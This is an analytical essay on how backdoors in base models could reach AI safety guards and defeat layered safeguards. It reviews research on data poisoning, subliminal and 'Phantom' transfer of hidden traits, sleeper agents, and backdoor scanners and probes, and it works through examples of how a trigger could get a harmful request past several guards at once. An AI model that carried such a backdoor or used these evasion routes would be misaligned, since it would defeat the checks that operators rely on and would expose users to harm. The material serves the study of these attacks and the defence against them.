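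A backdoor seems more likely to survive in Aegis than in Qwen3Guard, because NVIDIA trained only adapters for Aegis, using a small dataset. This judgement is based on evidence from encoders, chatbots and agents, so a single test on an actual guard could overturn it.

### What happens if the verdict is unreadable?

Gibberish was one of the payloads that survived Zhang and colleagues' chat training, and their jailbreak models also often broke down when the trigger was present. If a guard broke down this way, the result would depend on how the software that reads its verdict handled the output.

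Suppose a trigger makes a guard's first word almost random. The guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2%, "safe" 0.1%, and all other words combined 99.7%. The table shows how four possible rules would handle a harmful message.

| Rule in the surrounding software | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block if the answer is "unsafe" | Some other word | Admitted |
| Admit only if the answer is "safe" | Some other word | Blocked |
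| Block if the probability of "unsafe" is above 50% | 0.2% | Admitted |
| Block if "unsafe" has more than 50% of the two labels' combined probability | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 67% | Blocked |

The same gibberish gets a harmful message through under two of the rules and stops it under the other two. The last rule blocks the message only because "unsafe" happens to be more likely than "safe".

A guard with a classification head always gives a readable verdict, because the head scores the labels whatever internal state it receives. If that state is scrambled, the verdict may be wrong.

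Guards can also break down without an attacker. After the fine-tuning in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, all of Granite Guardian's answers to the harmful prompts were ambiguous: they neither refused nor complied. An operator can stop harmful messages from getting through this way by treating every ambiguous answer as "unsafe", but then harmless messages also get blocked whenever the guard malfunctions.

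### Could pretraining poison make a later attack on the guard easier?

Poisoned pretraining data might matter even if no working backdoor reaches the guard. One hypothesis is that the poison teaches the base model a false association, such as that monitoring systems treat a certain phrase as a sign of approval. A few poisoned examples in the guard's fine-tuning data could later make the guard act on this association. With a clean base model, those examples would have to teach the association as well. An attacker with access to both stages could therefore use fewer or less suspicious examples in the fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus and easier for a developer to inspect.

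Hu and colleagues' results make part of this plausible, because documents that stated a rule planted their backdoor much more effectively than documents that demonstrated the behaviour. But those agents needed no further poisoning, so the results don't show whether pretraining makes a later attack easier.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tests a similar interaction between later stages. The researchers poisoned supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both, with the same trigger, and measured how often the finished model complied with triggered harmful requests. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

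| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poison in the fine-tuning data had no visible effect after clean DPO, but it made poisoned DPO more effective. The researchers conclude that clean DPO deactivates the backdoor without erasing it. They also argue that splitting a fixed amount of poison between the two stages works better than putting it all in one. That claim is less secure because the percentages refer to two different datasets, so a total of 1.5% is not a fixed number of examples.

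The interaction was stronger with PPO. Poisoning either 5% of the preference model's data or 2% of the refusal examples had almost no effect on its own. Poisoning both restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A developer who tested each stage separately would have seen little sign of this risk.

Another result limits the hypothesis. In Llama-3 8B, poisoned PPO largely did not revive the backdoor when a clean DPO stage came between it and the earlier poisoned fine-tuning. Many guards start from instruction-tuned models, so clean chat training would come between the pretraining poison and the guard's fine-tuning. A guard made directly from pretrained weights, such as Llama Guard 3, would have no clean stage in between.

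In another experiment on Llama-3 8B, the fine-tuning poison and the DPO poison used different triggers. A clean preference model, which gives lower scores to more harmful responses, scored the responses at an average of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The DPO poison did little to strengthen the fine-tuning trigger, so an attacker would probably do best to use the same trigger at both stages.

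All of these models were chatbots, and the poisoning began after pretraining. The paper suggests, as a possible extension, studying how pretraining poison interacts with post-training poison. A direct test for guards would compare four models, one for each combination of a clean or poisoned base and clean or poisoned fine-tuning data. The hypothesis predicts that poisoning both stages would increase the guard's response to the trigger by more than the sum of the increases from poisoning each stage alone.

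### When a compromised model writes or labels the guard's data

A backdoor can also reach a guard through its training data, even if the guard's base model is clean. If a compromised model labels that data, it could pass on false verdicts, but only for texts that contain its trigger. More surprisingly, the data could pass on a model's traits even when the trigger is absent and no example looks suspicious.

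Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain how the main experiment works:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
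3. The researchers fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names the teacher's choice more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that a student can also inherit a teacher's misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against its developers' intentions, even after filters have removed every visible sign of it. The paper also reports subliminal learning in seven further tasks, so the effect is less likely to be limited to animals and numbers.

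### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. A simplified version shows the idea. Let δ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes, calculated at the shared starting point. On a given input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one training step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

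Δ = η · Jᵀ J δ

The product of this change with the teacher's own change is

δ · Δ = η · |Jδ|²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the training data. This is true whatever the training data is about.

Suppose a model has two weights, and one of its outputs on a number prompt rises by 2 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second. The trait changed the teacher's weights by δ = (0.1, 0.3), so this output is 0.5 higher in the teacher. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.1, 0.05). The dot product of this change with δ is 0.025, which is positive, so the student has moved towards the teacher's trait.

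A student that started from different weights has the same gap of 0.5 to close, but its output falls by 1 per unit of the second weight. Its weights change by (0.1, −0.05), and the product of this change with δ is −0.005. After the step, the student copies the teacher's output better but has moved slightly away from the trait. Without a shared start, the theorem doesn't guarantee movement in either direction.

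The experiments mostly fit this account. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues got negative results between models with independent starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer across models than within one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the student needs the same internal structures as the teacher to link the odd patterns in the numbers to the trait. It also notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroys the signal, so the signal does not seem to come from the text's meaning.

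The theorem's guarantee covers only one small training step near the shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a student may match the teacher's outputs through changes unrelated to the trait. As the teacher moves further from the starting point, its signal at first grows stronger, but the student may then recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change. Cloud and colleagues did observe transfer over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where the student acquired the teacher's trait by imitating extra outputs not used to name the digit. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes this transfer to the two sets of training steps staying aligned, which the theorem does not guarantee.

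The change δ covers only what happened after the labelling model and the guard were identical, so it excludes any backdoor in their common base model. The guard would have that backdoor from the start anyway. Subliminal learning could add a backdoor to the guard if the labelling model acquired one later, for example during instruction training, while the guard came from the clean base.

The formula also suggests that a well-hidden backdoor would transfer poorly. Unlike a love of owls, which can affect a model's behaviour all the time, such a backdoor should have little effect when the trigger is absent. If the model's outputs on ordinary text are almost unchanged, Jδ is close to zero and the student has almost nothing to learn from. A less well-hidden backdoor would change those outputs more and leave a stronger signal.

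### Would hidden signals survive in a guard's training data?

Subliminal learning depends on training details that vary between guards. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples per dataset and found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only under low-rank training.

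By this evidence, a guard like Llama Guard, whose developers retrained the whole model, would be fairly safe from hidden signals of this kind. NVIDIA's guards use adapters of rank 16, within the range where subliminal learning occurred in Qwen. But Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1, the family NVIDIA used to build Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2.

The effect also depends on whether the system prompt matches the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. Chatbot operators often write their own system prompts, which would weaken the effect. A guard normally receives much the same instructions in training and in use, so it would lack this protection.

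Labels also can't carry much hidden signal. A choice between "safe" and "unsafe" carries at most one bit of information, while three random three-digit numbers can carry about 30. A dataset of 11,000 labels therefore carries at most 11,000 bits, and the correct answers take up most of that capacity.

Even so, a judge's choices can sometimes pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a student wrote two responses to each prompt and a judge wrote which one it preferred. The student showed no significant change when the judge's bias came only from its system prompt, but picked up more of the bias when it was in the judge's weights. A backdoored labelling model would also carry its backdoor in its weights, but these results are preliminary and concern general preferences.

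*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass from a judge to a student model through the judge's numerical scores. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for an animal, and the student wrote only invented words or numbers. The paper mainly measures small shifts in the probabilities the student assigned to different animal names, which is a weaker result than a change in its answers. Traits could also pass this way from a guard to a chatbot, since the Qwen team used a guard's scores to train a chatbot of the same family.

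Transfer may not always require a shared starting model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining corpus, size or architecture. One of its methods was to train students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than a single label. Training a guard to match another model's probabilities would be closer to that experiment than training it only on labels.

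### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) claim in *Phantom Transfer* that ordinary-looking text can pass a hidden preference from one model to another in an unrelated family. They contrast this with subliminal learning, where training Qwen on data from GPT-4o had almost no effect.

Their teachers, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, answered about 52,000 general instructions. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct the teacher to favour a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and the user's prompt to request short answers. They then removed answers that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target or that another model rated as favourable to it. Most of the remaining answers looked like training data for a concise assistant.

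They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on these datasets, then gave each model 50 versions of a request to name its favourite religion, president or other relevant item. For nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, the student named the target clearly more often than a model trained on clean answers did. One exception was Stalin with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, perhaps because that model would not adopt the role.

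The effect also appeared in three more students, trained on 20,000 examples from Gemma-3-12B. The table shows how often each named the target. After clean training, that rate was 0% for all three.

| Model trained on the answers | Catholicism as target | Reagan as target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14B) | 12% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | 40% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 38% | 6% |

Transfer was not consistently strongest within the teacher's own family, although the theorem about shared starting weights might suggest it would be. It was weakest for Reagan in Gemma 4, a newer member of that family. The large differences between targets also make it hard to predict whether a given trait will transfer.

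Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, a model that knew the target and the method removed suspicious examples, and in another, a model paraphrased every answer. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on data from Gemma-3-12B. For the undefended comparison, the researchers removed a random 10% of examples.

| Target | Random removal | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
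|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The paper calls the reductions from these two defences marginal. That is fair for the filter in most cases, but paraphrasing cut three of the four rates by at least half. The preference for every target still remained after paraphrasing, and a developer would not normally know what to look for.

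It is unclear what carries the preference. It still transferred after the informed filter removed examples related to the target, which is evidence against the suspicion that a few visible traces were responsible. Draganov and colleagues discuss this suspicion in a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. The pro-Stalin data, for example, repeatedly mentioned "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. The paper suggests that models from different families learn similar associations from human text, so subtle wording choices point towards the same target in all of them. This would explain why paraphrasing destroys the signal in ordinary subliminal learning but only weakens Phantom Transfer.

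Draganov and colleagues also made the preference depend on a trigger. They trained models on 50,000 examples, half of them poisoned, so that mentions of Reagan made the models favour Catholicism more. The effect appeared in all four original student models, and neither the informed filter nor paraphrasing stopped it. The reverse link, from Catholicism to Reagan, worked much worse. A mild change in preference is also a much smaller change than getting a guard to label a bomb recipe "safe".

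Phantom Transfer needed many more poisoned examples than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Its success depended on the poisoned share of the data, with 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The share probably mattered because the preference was meant to show all the time, so every clean example worked against it, whereas clean text rarely contradicts a backdoor with a rare trigger. An outsider would struggle to control 40% of a guard's training data, but a compromised model that writes the data for a developer could affect all of it.

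The form of a guard's data is a greater obstacle. Poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, transferred the preference much better than answers to narrower questions. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the most open-ended prompts produced the target in more than half of the answers, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended prompts. A one-word verdict leaves a compromised model less freedom than almost any other answer. Guards that explain their decisions may be more exposed, because their training data can include long reasoning that another model wrote.

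## What happens to layered safeguards when several share a backdoored base?

Operators often use more than one safeguard, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. The bank described at the start might have three: a guard for customers' messages, a protected model trained to refuse harmful requests, and another guard for replies. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows defence in depth from fields such as nuclear safety, where the layers are supposed to be independent. The bank's layers may not be independent if it built all three from one base model.

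Layered safeguards are much more reliable when they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, all of them fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

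### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, such as the only pump in a cooling system. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because of one shared fault. For example, a flood might disable both of a power station's backup generators, even though neither is a single point of failure, because the other could do its job. The IAEA's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992), a manual from the UN's nuclear agency, covers such failures.

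Software can make such failures more abrupt. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, Wyman and Johnson discuss introducing digital controls into nuclear reactors. They note that hardware failures with a common cause often happen at different times, which has helped plants cope with them. If two pumps from a faulty batch wear out months apart, engineers can replace the second after the first breaks. But identical software in identical systems can fail everywhere at once. A backdoor is like the software, since one message could trigger it in every layer within seconds.

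Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model, which dates from Fleming (1974), *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. Let Q be the probability that a layer misses a harmful request, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a cause common to all the layers. With n layers, the probability that they all miss is approximately

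βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. The table applies the formula to three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests. All inputs are illustrative.

| β | Shared cause | Coinciding separate misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.50% | 0.09% | 0.59% |
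| 20% | 2.00% | 0.05% | 2.05% |

With a β of 5%, the total is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.095³, or 0.59%, almost six times the 0.1% for independent layers. More layers of the same kind would hardly help. A fourth would cut the total only to 0.51%, whereas a fourth independent layer would cut the 0.1% to 0.01%.

The model assumes that a shared cause disables every layer. Some later models, such as the alpha-factor model, also allow for causes that disable only some layers.

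### How often do language models miss the same things?

A β of 5% may be optimistic for safeguards made from language models, even without a backdoor. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested layers that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them labelled for blocking. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and four language models, three of them from Anthropic's Claude family, acted as judges.

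The table compares the number of dangerous actions that all layers in a group missed with the number expected from multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

| Layers | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges (Haiku and Opus) | 6 of 560 | 29 of 560 |
| All three Claude judges | 1 of 560 | 26 of 560 |
| Text patterns and Claude Opus | 8 of 560 | 7 of 560 |

When used alone, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Fitting the beta-factor model to their joint misses gives a β, the share of misses attributed to a common cause, of about 46%. By contrast, the text patterns and Opus missed about as many of the same actions as expected if their misses were independent.

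Some of the judges' overlap probably occurred because certain actions are hard for any model to assess. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap to difficulty, depending on the method, and concluded that the data were insufficient to determine the share. The text patterns also looked less independent on another research team's set of risky code, where every layer missed most of the cases. On that set, their overlap with the judges was about halfway between the level expected by chance and complete overlap.

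These were ordinary errors by chat models prompted to act as judges, and nobody adapted the actions to get past the judges. The results show that safeguards can miss many of the same actions without a backdoor, but they don't show how often a backdoor would disable several safeguards at once.

### What changes when the attacker has the trigger?

The beta-factor calculation gives an average over all harmful requests. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request they send, so the average is a poor estimate of their chance of success.

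Suppose that the base model contains a backdoor and that each of the bank's three layers inherits it with probability 0.8. A layer with the backdoor always misses a triggered request, and a layer without it misses 10%, as before. These inputs are illustrative too. Each layer then misses a triggered request with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

and all three miss it with probability 0.82³, or about 55%. One ordinary layer, which misses 10%, would do better than these three do together.

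The backdoor would barely change the average miss rate. If one harmful request in 10,000 contained the trigger, the share of all harmful requests that got past the three layers would rise from 0.100% to about 0.106%.

The next table varies the probability of inheritance and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Probability that each layer inherits the backdoor | Each layer misses | All three miss |
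|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 55% |

Even at 0.1, a triggered request is about seven times as likely to get through as an ordinary harmful one.

The 55% is an average across possible systems, not the success rate against a particular one, because whether each layer has the backdoor is fixed before the attack. There is a 51% chance that all three layers have it, in which case every triggered request gets through. There is a 38% chance that exactly two have it, in which case 10% of triggered requests get through. When only two have it, an attacker could keep rewording the request. If each wording had an independent chance of success, 20 attempts would raise the overall probability of getting through from 55% to 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a guard that catches one wording is likely to catch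 similar ones.

The calculation also treats each layer's inheritance of the backdoor as independent. If a developer fine-tuned both guards in much the same way, a backdoor that survived in one would be more likely to survive in the other. If the three layers always inherited the backdoor together or not at all, the probability that all three missed a triggered request would be 80%.

### Is a shared base a single point of failure?

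*Foundation models in brief* (2022) states that foundation models, another name for base models, "constitute a single point of failure". Its example is a model that has memorised private data, which every model adapted from it could then leak. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a fault in such a model to a defective part used in many cars or aeroplanes. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) quotes a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects. But the 2021 report calls for research into how far training on similar data causes uniform failures in adapted models, and acknowledges that developers might remove a behaviour during adaptation.

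For backdoors, the claim is too strong. A backdoor in the base makes all the layers fail together only if three conditions hold:

- The backdoor survives fine-tuning in each layer.
- The trigger reaches each layer.
- The trigger's effect in each layer favours the attacker.

The 55% calculation assumed that the trigger always reached every layer and always helped the attacker. If instead, in each layer, the backdoor survives with probability 0.8, the trigger arrives with probability 0.9, and it helps the attacker with probability 0.5, then the backdoor works in a given layer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. Counting ordinary misses as well, all three layers miss a triggered request about 7.6% of the time. These inputs are also illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on whether the trigger arrives and helps the attacker, as well as on whether the backdoor survives.

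**Survival** can differ between layers from the same base, because developers give them different kinds and amounts of later training.

Whether a trigger reaches a guard depends on what the guard reads. A guard that reads the prompt receives any trigger the user types. A guard that reads only the response receives the trigger only if the protected model repeats it, for example by quoting the user's question. Many response guards, including Llama Guard, also read the prompt, because a reply such as "about two spoonfuls" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Removing the prompt would keep some triggers away from the guard but make it worse at judging such replies.

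**Effect** may be the hardest condition for an attacker to meet. The prompt guard has to output "safe", the protected model has to give a usable answer, and the response guard has to output "safe". One backdoor in the base model would have to produce all three results, even though each of the three models was later trained differently.

In the earlier example of guards A and B, each trigger produced "safe" in one guard and "unsafe" in the other, so neither trigger would get a message past both. The attacker also gains nothing by disabling the guards if the trigger makes the protected model produce gibberish, as happened with many of Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak prompts.

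A check that uses no language model can't inherit a backdoor from a base model. The bank could use ordinary software to refuse any transfer above a fixed sum, whatever the chatbot requests. But such checks are often narrow. Yang's text patterns missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two collections used to improve them, but 52.9% in a third collection from areas the patterns did not cover. An attacker who knows the patterns can also write text that matches none of them.

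Even a weak check can be useful against a backdoor. Suppose the bank replaces its response guard with a rule-based check that misses half of all harmful requests, with or without the trigger. Under the assumptions of the 55% calculation, the share of triggered requests that get through falls to 0.82² × 0.5, or 34%. The share of ordinary harmful requests that get through rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Keeping the response guard and adding the check would lower these shares to 28% and 0.05%.

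### Why would ordinary tests find nothing wrong?

A well-hidden backdoor does nothing when the trigger is absent. If no test prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored guard and a benign one can have the same miss rate, so the tests cannot distinguish them. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of how the guard performs on untriggered requests.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a chatbot fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that began with a particular marker. Without the marker, its rate of misaligned responses was 6.33%, and it refused harmful requests about as often as the original model did. An AI auditor with access to the fine-tuning data, among other evidence, identified the trigger. A guard developer who downloads a base model usually has no comparable access to its training data.

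Testing the layers together would reveal ordinary misses that they share, as Yang's experiment did, but it would not expose a shared backdoor to testers without the trigger. In the illustration with three independent layers, those testers would still find that about 0.1% of harmful requests got through, even if all three layers contained the backdoor.

A trigger that occurs in normal writing might appear in a test set by chance, but testers could easily overlook its effect. Suppose one harmful prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the test set has 2,000 harmful prompts. A guard that misses 10% would miss about 200 of them. The two triggered prompts would add at most two more misses, while chance commonly moves the total by about 13 in either direction.

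Red-teamers are more likely to find unusual failures because they actively search for them. They might disguise a request as fiction, translate it or split it over several messages, but none of these methods gives them much reason to type a particular rare string. Fixing any ordinary weaknesses they find would lower the measured miss rate but might not affect the backdoor.

Individual miss rates are also a poor guide to how much protection a layer adds against ordinary requests. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the rule layer, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting cases it referred to a human as misses. But the new patterns caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) makes a related criticism of measuring attack success rates for individual models, which assumes that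 an attacker targets each model separately.

### What would a different base change?

The bank could build its response guard from another company's base model. A backdoor in the first company's weights would then have no direct route into that guard. If the new guard missed 10% of triggered requests, the same rate as for other harmful requests, the probability that all three layers missed such a request would fall from 55% to 0.82² × 0.1, or 6.7%.

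A different base could still contain poison from the public web, because both companies may have collected the same pages. If there were a 0.3 probability that the new guard had a working backdoor with the same trigger, it would miss 37% of triggered requests on average, and about 25% would get past all three layers. The benefit of changing the base therefore depends on how the poison got in. It could also shrink if a compromised model helped write or label the new guard's training data.

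Models from different companies can have similar weaknesses even if none of them has been poisoned. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* attributes this risk to overlapping pretraining data, similar architectures, shared training methods and distillation. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which studied whether different systems fail the same people, found that sharing training data appeared to make their outcomes more alike.

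Evidence from programming supports the same conclusion. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They also found that many of the programs failed together.

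Yang tested a judge from DeepSeek alongside those from Anthropic and OpenAI. To compare pairs of judges, Yang calculated how many independent layers would have the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two fully independent judges would score 2. Counting referrals to a human as misses, pairs that included the DeepSeek judge scored between 1.26 and 1.34, and pairs of Claude judges scored between 1.22 and 1.32. Changing the vendor therefore did little to reduce shared errors.

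Despite this result, a different base should help more against a tampered checkpoint than against ordinary errors. Models from several companies may all misjudge a difficult request, but there is no similar reason for them all to respond to a secret string that someone planted in one company's weights. The benefit against poisoned web text should fall somewhere in between.

A developer who finds a backdoor in one layer has more reason to suspect the other layers built on the same base. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follows a similar principle. When it assesses a deficiency that could have affected a group of redundant components, it adjusts the estimated probability of a common-cause failure. How those groups are defined can depend on factors such as manufacturer and maintenance. According to a report on defining them, the NRC's methods may sometimes overestimate the risk.

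Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the base model contains a backdoor, and an 80% chance that any given layer built on the base would inherit it. The chance that a given layer has inherited a backdoor is then 0.8%. If the developer finds a backdoor in the prompt guard and traces it to the base, the chance that each other layer built on that base has inherited it rises to 80%. The increase should be smaller if the developer cannot trace the source, because the backdoor might have come from the prompt guard's fine-tuning data.

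## Can a backdoor in a base model be found or removed?

Researchers can find most of the simple backdoors they plant in small and medium-sized models, and they can usually remove most of a backdoor's effect once they know its trigger. Both tasks are much harder when the trigger is unusual or the attacker adapts to the search. No one appears to have tested these methods on a safety classifier fine-tuned from a poisoned base model.

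A detection method's detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. If backdoored models are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 models on a hub contain a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. It will flag 9 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the models it flags will contain a backdoor.

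### Early work: a competition and probes

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in several chat models. Each trigger was a string that made a model comply with any harmful request. Participants knew that the models had backdoors and what the backdoors did, so the contest did not test whether anyone could tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The organisers released the models and datasets for later research.

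Also in 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents like those of Hubinger and colleagues. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as its input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes had an AUROC above 99% for detecting that a model was about to carry out its payload. This means that a probe gives a state from just before the payload a higher score than one from normal behaviour more than 99% of the time. Some probes needed no examples of the trigger, because the researchers built them from general pairs of statements, such as the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous.

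A probe of this kind detects a backdoor only while the backdoor is active. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a developer checking an unfamiliar model does not have. A probe might be more useful on a deployed guard, where it could check every message, including the attacker's.

It is still unknown whether probes work on backdoors that nobody planted for a test, because the studies since then have also used planted ones. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, came closer to a realistic case. They studied backdoors from pretraining, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, where a trigger made the model switch language. They listed the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing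 the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists. If a backdoor reuses a model's ordinary components in this way, its activity may be harder to distinguish from normal behaviour, although Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenders could exploit the overlap.

A successful probe does not necessarily show how to remove a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the payload.

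Qin, Hua and colleagues used models' internal states to look for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They could work out the trigger in toy backdoors when they knew the payload, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a scanner that needs only a model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and works in four steps:

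1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues from there. Many backdoored models then reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
2. It collects strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It places each candidate string before some ordinary questions and scores the effect.
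4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. If any candidate changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The score in the third step is the average over the questions of

γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a lower total is more suspicious. A measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate, which is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes it almost separately. H measures the randomness of the output, with adjustments for empty or repetitive answers. D is high if the model would still give its usual answer with the candidate present.

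The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hostile phrase. The scanner caught 36 of them (88%), including 10 of the 12 based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also caught five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code, and flagged none of 13 clean models. But with so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

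The scanner can expose a backdoor by recovering only part of its trigger, because an inexact trigger can still activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger often activated it.

These models learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, and the main experiments scanned them without further clean training. A base model poisoned through web text might have been trained on the poison much earlier, among trillions of other tokens, and might be less likely to reproduce it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional franchise, and only one was related to the backdoor. The test used plain sampling rather than the complete scanner, but it suggests that triggers without fixed wording are harder to recover.

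Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Patronus

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, looked for backdoors that tie a trigger to a fixed internal vector, like the 2021 attack by Shen, Ji and colleagues described earlier. Such a backdoor showed clearly in a poisoned BERT, where different texts with the same trigger had almost identical vectors. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), compared with 0.65 in a clean BERT. Adding a trigger to a text also changed its vector almost completely in the poisoned model, where its similarity to the original was 0.08, compared with 0.97 in the clean one.

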